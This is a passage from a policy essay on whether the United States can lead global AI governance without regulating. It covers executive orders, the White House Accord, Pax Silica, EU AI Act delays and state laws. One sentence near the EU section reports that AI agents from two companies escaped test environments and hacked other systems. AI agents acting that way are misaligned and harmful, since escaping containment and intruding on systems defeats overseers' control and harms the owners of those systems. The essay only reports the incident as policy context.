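The code is still good evidence that American domestic policy can spread, and it took only about three months. But the policy that spread was a list of promises with no legal force, and the G7 code has none either. This supports the claim that a government gains influence by having a usable text ready when others need one, which is a weaker claim than the title of Meltzer's May article makes. The White House probably also had an advantage that few governments share, because the companies whose agreement mattered most were American.

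### Federal purchasing

Meltzer expected companies to follow the standards of their largest customer, the federal government, but this expectation had the least time to come true. The order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB issued the rules in March 2024 and added guidance on purchasing in October.

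The rules covered AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as software that screens job applicants or identifies criminal suspects. Agencies had to test these systems in real conditions and check whether those that affected rights treated demographic groups differently. In Brookings (2024), Cameron Kerry, like Meltzer, expected the rules to reach the wider market. He reported that Bradford, the scholar of the Brussels effect, had called the order "the mother of all AI legislation".

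Kerry noticed that OMB's definitions of risk resembled the EU's high-risk categories and saw this as a sign of transatlantic agreement. The resemblance complicates Meltzer's argument, because a company that changed its products to suit American agencies would have been moving towards rules that Europe had proposed first. Its behaviour would therefore be little evidence of who was leading.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, and they could ask for waivers. Sorelle Friedler, in the same collection, questioned how fully agencies would report. Under an earlier order, the Justice Department had listed only four uses of AI in 2023, none of them facial recognition, although government auditors had found that it used facial recognition extensively.

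### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it and seven weeks after the agencies' deadline. A few days later, a new order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order.

The order's revocation showed the obvious weakness of governing AI by executive order. Republicans had promised to revoke it in their 2024 platform, and Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings had warned that it needed support from Congress to protect it from party politics. Raul and Mushka had counted speed among the order's strengths, since its requirements would apply well before most of the EU's, but a president can also undo an order faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

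The revocation ended the order's reporting requirement but left many of the voluntary measures in place. NIST's risk framework did not depend on the order. The companies' commitments were to last until regulation arrived, and no American president could withdraw the G7 code. The safety institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a narrower policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

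The loss of the reporting duty matters more to a country that wants to lead than the duty's modest content suggests. Bach and Newman warned that regulators need years to gain influence abroad, and the Commerce Department had little more than a year. A foreign official considering the American approach in 2024 also had good reason to wait for the election.

### The order and the accord of 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which told the National Security Agency and others to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers of the most capable models could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

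The administration opens the order by arguing that the United States leads in AI because it refuses to burden the industry with regulation, but that new capabilities still call for cooperation on security. Kit Conklin, one of the experts in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), agreed that this voluntary approach was better than licensing because it let officials study the risks without losing ground to China. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the order an important step but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer can decline to take part.

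Unlike Biden's order, which required a few companies to report, this one doesn't require any to. It is also harder for other governments to copy, because they are not allowed to see its test. Will LaRivee, another of the experts, still saw a narrow chance for shared benchmarks and joint procedures for disclosing software flaws.

The administration bound one company that month without any AI statute. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The controls had an immediate effect abroad but gave other governments no rule to adopt.

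On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

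The accord addresses a problem that the 2023 commitments left open, because the companies have now agreed to have an outside auditor check their work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight. An auditor who checks a company against standards it wrote may find little wrong. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

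Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, written shortly before the accord, argued that companies already had internal safety systems and needed independent standards and audits, not an agency under White House control. This approach would answer Wheeler's objection if the body setting the standards were truly independent of the companies.

The accord could still become a model for other countries by Meltzer's looser 2023 standard. Its lack of legal force would not prevent this, since the G7 quickly reused the earlier voluntary commitments, and many legal systems already require companies to have auditors and board committees. But in 2023 the White House said from the start that it would work with allies on an international code, whereas at the 2026 signing Trump spoke of AI mainly as a race with China and said there would be no second place.

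## Whether the United States can lead without regulating

The Trump administration's view of AI leadership is close to the opposite of Meltzer's. Its officials think other countries will follow whoever supplies their technology, so American influence depends on having the best models and chips, exporting them, and building alliances around them. They think heavy rules at home would weaken American leadership by slowing the companies that other countries want to buy from.

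### The case for leading through markets

Vice President JD Vance made this argument to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and said the United States had every part of the "AI stack", from chip design to applications. He attributed this lead to an "open regulatory environment" that encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

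Vance then invited other countries to "follow that model, if it makes sense for your nations". Meltzer had complained in 2023 that the United States had no model to present, and Vance was offering light regulation as one. That model is of little use to a legislature that wants to pass an AI law, because it contains nothing to copy. It may encourage a government that would rather wait, but it is hard to tell whether such a government is following the United States or would have done nothing anyway.

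The administration set out a fuller programme that July in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*. Its central claim is that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" (quoted from the 2025 version annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank). The administration therefore wants to sell the whole AI stack, including standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It expects countries that cannot buy from the United States to turn to America's rivals. At home, it wants agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI.

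The export strategy has a precedent. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS notes that Chinese companies such as Huawei often beat Western competitors in building 4G and 5G networks because they sold equipment, financing and support as one package. In *Unpacking the Trump Administration's Plan to Win the AI Race* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), James Lewis argues that export controls will not preserve the American lead, but that building the world's AI infrastructure will put American technology at the centre of the digital economy.

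The R Street Institute argues that regulation would endanger all this. Its *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, a response to Biden's executive order, warned that layers of permission could hold back American developers just as they faced fierce competition from China. It described regulation as Europe's leading digital export. After the Paris speech, the institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* added that if regulation cripples Western companies, autocratic governments will fill the gap, and free speech, privacy and civil rights will suffer.

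The evidence that technology brings influence is much stronger than the evidence that regulation would destroy that influence. Few governments can ignore a supplier as large as the United States. It has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel whose report is summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

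The damage from regulation is harder to demonstrate. R Street was already calling the EU an "innovation backwater" in October 2023, before the AI Act was law, so the Act cannot explain Europe's weakness, though older digital rules may have contributed. Jon Bateman argues in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) that AI companies gained trillions of dollars in market value while US states were supposedly overburdening them with laws. But most of those laws covered particular uses within one state, so his evidence does not settle what a strict federal licensing system would do.

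Selling a product also differs from setting the rules for it, though the two may overlap for AI. Alina Polyakova, the president of CEPA, argues in *How — and who — should govern AI?* that governments cannot keep up with AI, and that the safeguards and permissions developers build into their systems increasingly shape how people use AI around the world. If she is right, a foreign ministry that buys an American model adopts some American rules without passing any. But the companies choose those rules and can change them, so OpenAI or Anthropic would be leading more than Washington. This kind of leadership also works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote in 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in capability and use.

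The administration also relies on regulation more than Vance's speech suggests. In the Action Plan, it considers using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule against allies that undercut American export controls. The rule extends those controls to some goods made abroad. Export controls are binding American law, and they fit Bach and Newman's finding that authority in a single field can be enough for influence in that field.

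### Pax Silica

The best evidence that this strategy attracts followers is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and infrastructure for AI. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined around a second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 by Tanner and colleagues' count. ITIF counted 25 by August.

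At the June summit, the United States and 34 other nations also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). This is closer to leadership in Meltzer's sense, because the signatories adopted shared wording about regulation. They say they aim to champion "a pro-growth regulatory environment" and support policies that promote innovation and investment. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

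The statement's wording is softer than that summary. It names no law that a government should repeal or avoid, and it also calls for AI that is "secure and trusted". A government could sign the statement, then pass a law like the EU AI Act and defend it as the way to earn that trust.

The Pax Silica declaration is not binding either. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but concedes that it has produced few tangible results. He also reports that critics call it unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent for leaving out Canada and Mexico. One early project is a system to speed up and track shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports.

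The EU appears to have joined Pax Silica for reasons other than coming to share the American view of regulation. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* calls the timing awkward, since the EU's sovereignty agenda aims to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, including American ones.

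In November 2026, a smaller group of ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the United States, Japan, India, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories, but not the EU.

Pax Silica shows that a government can build a coalition around AI without a comprehensive AI law, but not that such a law would hinder the effort. The EU joined after adopting the AI Act, and countries that want American chips and customers would presumably still want them if Congress passed a statute. Vance said that leading did not mean going it alone, so he and Meltzer disagree less about the need for partners than about what the United States should offer them.

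### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

Supporters of the American approach can also point to the EU's retreat on its own AI rules. In the summer of 2026, the EU completed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws that postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months.

American officials had applied pressure. In Paris, Vance attacked the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. But Europeans also had their own reasons for wanting a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. When the Commission proposed the delay that November, it said the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

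Late standards and the burden on European industry are enough to explain the EU's delay, though American pressure may have made it easier to agree on. The postponed duties depend heavily on the missing standards, and they fall on European as well as American companies that sell AI for purposes such as hiring or medical care. If the EU had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it would have had most reason to postpone its rules for general-purpose models, because American companies build most of the leading ones. Instead it let the Commission's powers over those models begin on schedule in August 2026.

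The EU's delay of part of its AI Act is weak evidence of American leadership, because the EU did not replace that part with an American rule. Tanner and colleagues also note that the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August as planned.

### What others have done without Washington

The European Commission's new powers are a clear sign that technological strength does not protect American companies from other governments' rules. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments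 and hacked other systems.

The AI Act binds any company that sells in the EU, so the lack of an American AI law did not cause this. An American law could still have helped those companies by making it easier to reach the agreements Meltzer wanted, in which countries recognise each other's tests and audits. A government that requires no tests has little to offer in such a deal, so on this point the lack of regulation probably does weaken the American position.

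Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

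The promises were too loose to require an American statute, and weeks earlier the administration had secured companies' agreement to outside audits in the White House Accord. The United States therefore appears to have chosen to stay out. It had also declined to sign the statement from the 2025 Paris summit and gave no official reason, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

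The administration had also become suspicious of the kind of text the United States had helped to spread in 2023. In the Action Plan, it complained that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome regulations and "vague 'codes of conduct'". Michael Depp of CNAS pointed out that the United States had proposed many vague codes itself. When G7 leaders met at Évian in June 2026, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, which had produced the 2023 code. Tanner and colleagues do not say who was responsible for the omission. But a government that wants its wording to last has to keep promoting it, and new regulation at home cannot replace that work.

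China has meanwhile been building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation.

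This should not be read as a response to the gap in American law. In the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that month, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If many governments want computing power, skills and investment more than a statute to copy, Vance's offer suits them better than Meltzer's. But China can make a similar offer, and Janet Egan of CNAS warned in 2025 that American companies had neglected the practical applications that many countries want most.

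Meltzer's argument still partly holds here. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel counts the capacity to govern AI as part of the divide between countries, alongside infrastructure and talent. A government seeking help to build up its regulators may want to see how another country's regulators work, and the United States has less to show than the EU.

### State laws and credibility abroad

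American states have been writing binding AI rules that Congress has not. California's SB 53 was the first state law on the most advanced models, and New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Scott Singer, one of Bateman's colleagues, describes SB 53 as a compromise that industry accepted, with a mechanism for deferring to a federal standard. New York's move towards California's approach suggests that other legislatures can use the text, which is part of what Meltzer wanted from an American model. But states cannot represent the country in the G7 or negotiate its trade agreements, and the federal government has turned against many of their laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to look for ways to withhold grants from states with "onerous" ones. The order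 could not cancel any state law by itself, and the Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a spending bill. Still, a foreign official would take a risk by treating SB 53 as the American position while the federal government was looking for ways to override state laws.

The order prompted an argument very close to Meltzer's. In CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, Aalok Mehta wrote that the United States "cannot credibly push for a unified regulatory approach globally" without a plan of its own, backed by legislation. He thinks that overriding state laws is a worthwhile goal once Congress has something to put in their place, and that conflicting laws abroad could slow American companies just as conflicting state laws might. This gives a deregulatory government a practical reason to want a federal law,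 because it needs to show other countries what simpler rules look like if it hopes to persuade them to simplify their own.

### Trust in American exports

Even an export strategy depends on whether foreign customers expect to keep their access. Several supporters of parts of the Action Plan doubted from the start that they would. Geoff Gertz of CNAS thought that American trade policy had led allies to question whether they could trust the United States as a partner. Navin Girishankar of CSIS warned that unstable tariffs and changing export controls made the government hard to predict.

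The controls that shut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave those doubts a concrete example. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the government damaged its own export strategy by imposing them. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which are meant to give them more control over the technology they use. Many of these projects presumably began before the cutoff, so they are better evidence of earlier distrust than of distrust the cutoff caused.

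Kerry had seen something similar as acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers looked for alternatives to American services, and the EU's highest court later struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The Obama administration released more information and added safeguards, but Kerry thinks the distrust lasted.

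His argument is especially awkward for the administration because he uses its own measure of success. Kerry writes that within a few weeks, officials went from opposing almost any AI regulation to a voluntary review of new models, and then to effectively shutting down the most advanced ones. He wants Congress to replace these "haphazard lurches" with a settled process for reviewing powerful models, followed by requirements on risk assessment, monitoring, transparency and privacy.

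The damage is easier to predict than to measure. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in the same month as the cutoff, so the episode did not stop governments from joining an American-led initiative. But a government risks little by signing a declaration, while a hospital network or defence ministry that builds its work around an American model has much more to lose if Washington cuts it off. What such institutions buy over the next few years will be a better test of Kerry's claim.

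Kerry's remedy is also broader than the problem he identifies. Foreign customers lost access because the government used its export control powers abruptly, and a law on privacy and risk assessment would leave those powers intact. Of his proposals, the settled review process would help most, provided Congress also limited when the government could act outside it. Buyers abroad could then judge how likely they were to lose a model they depended on.
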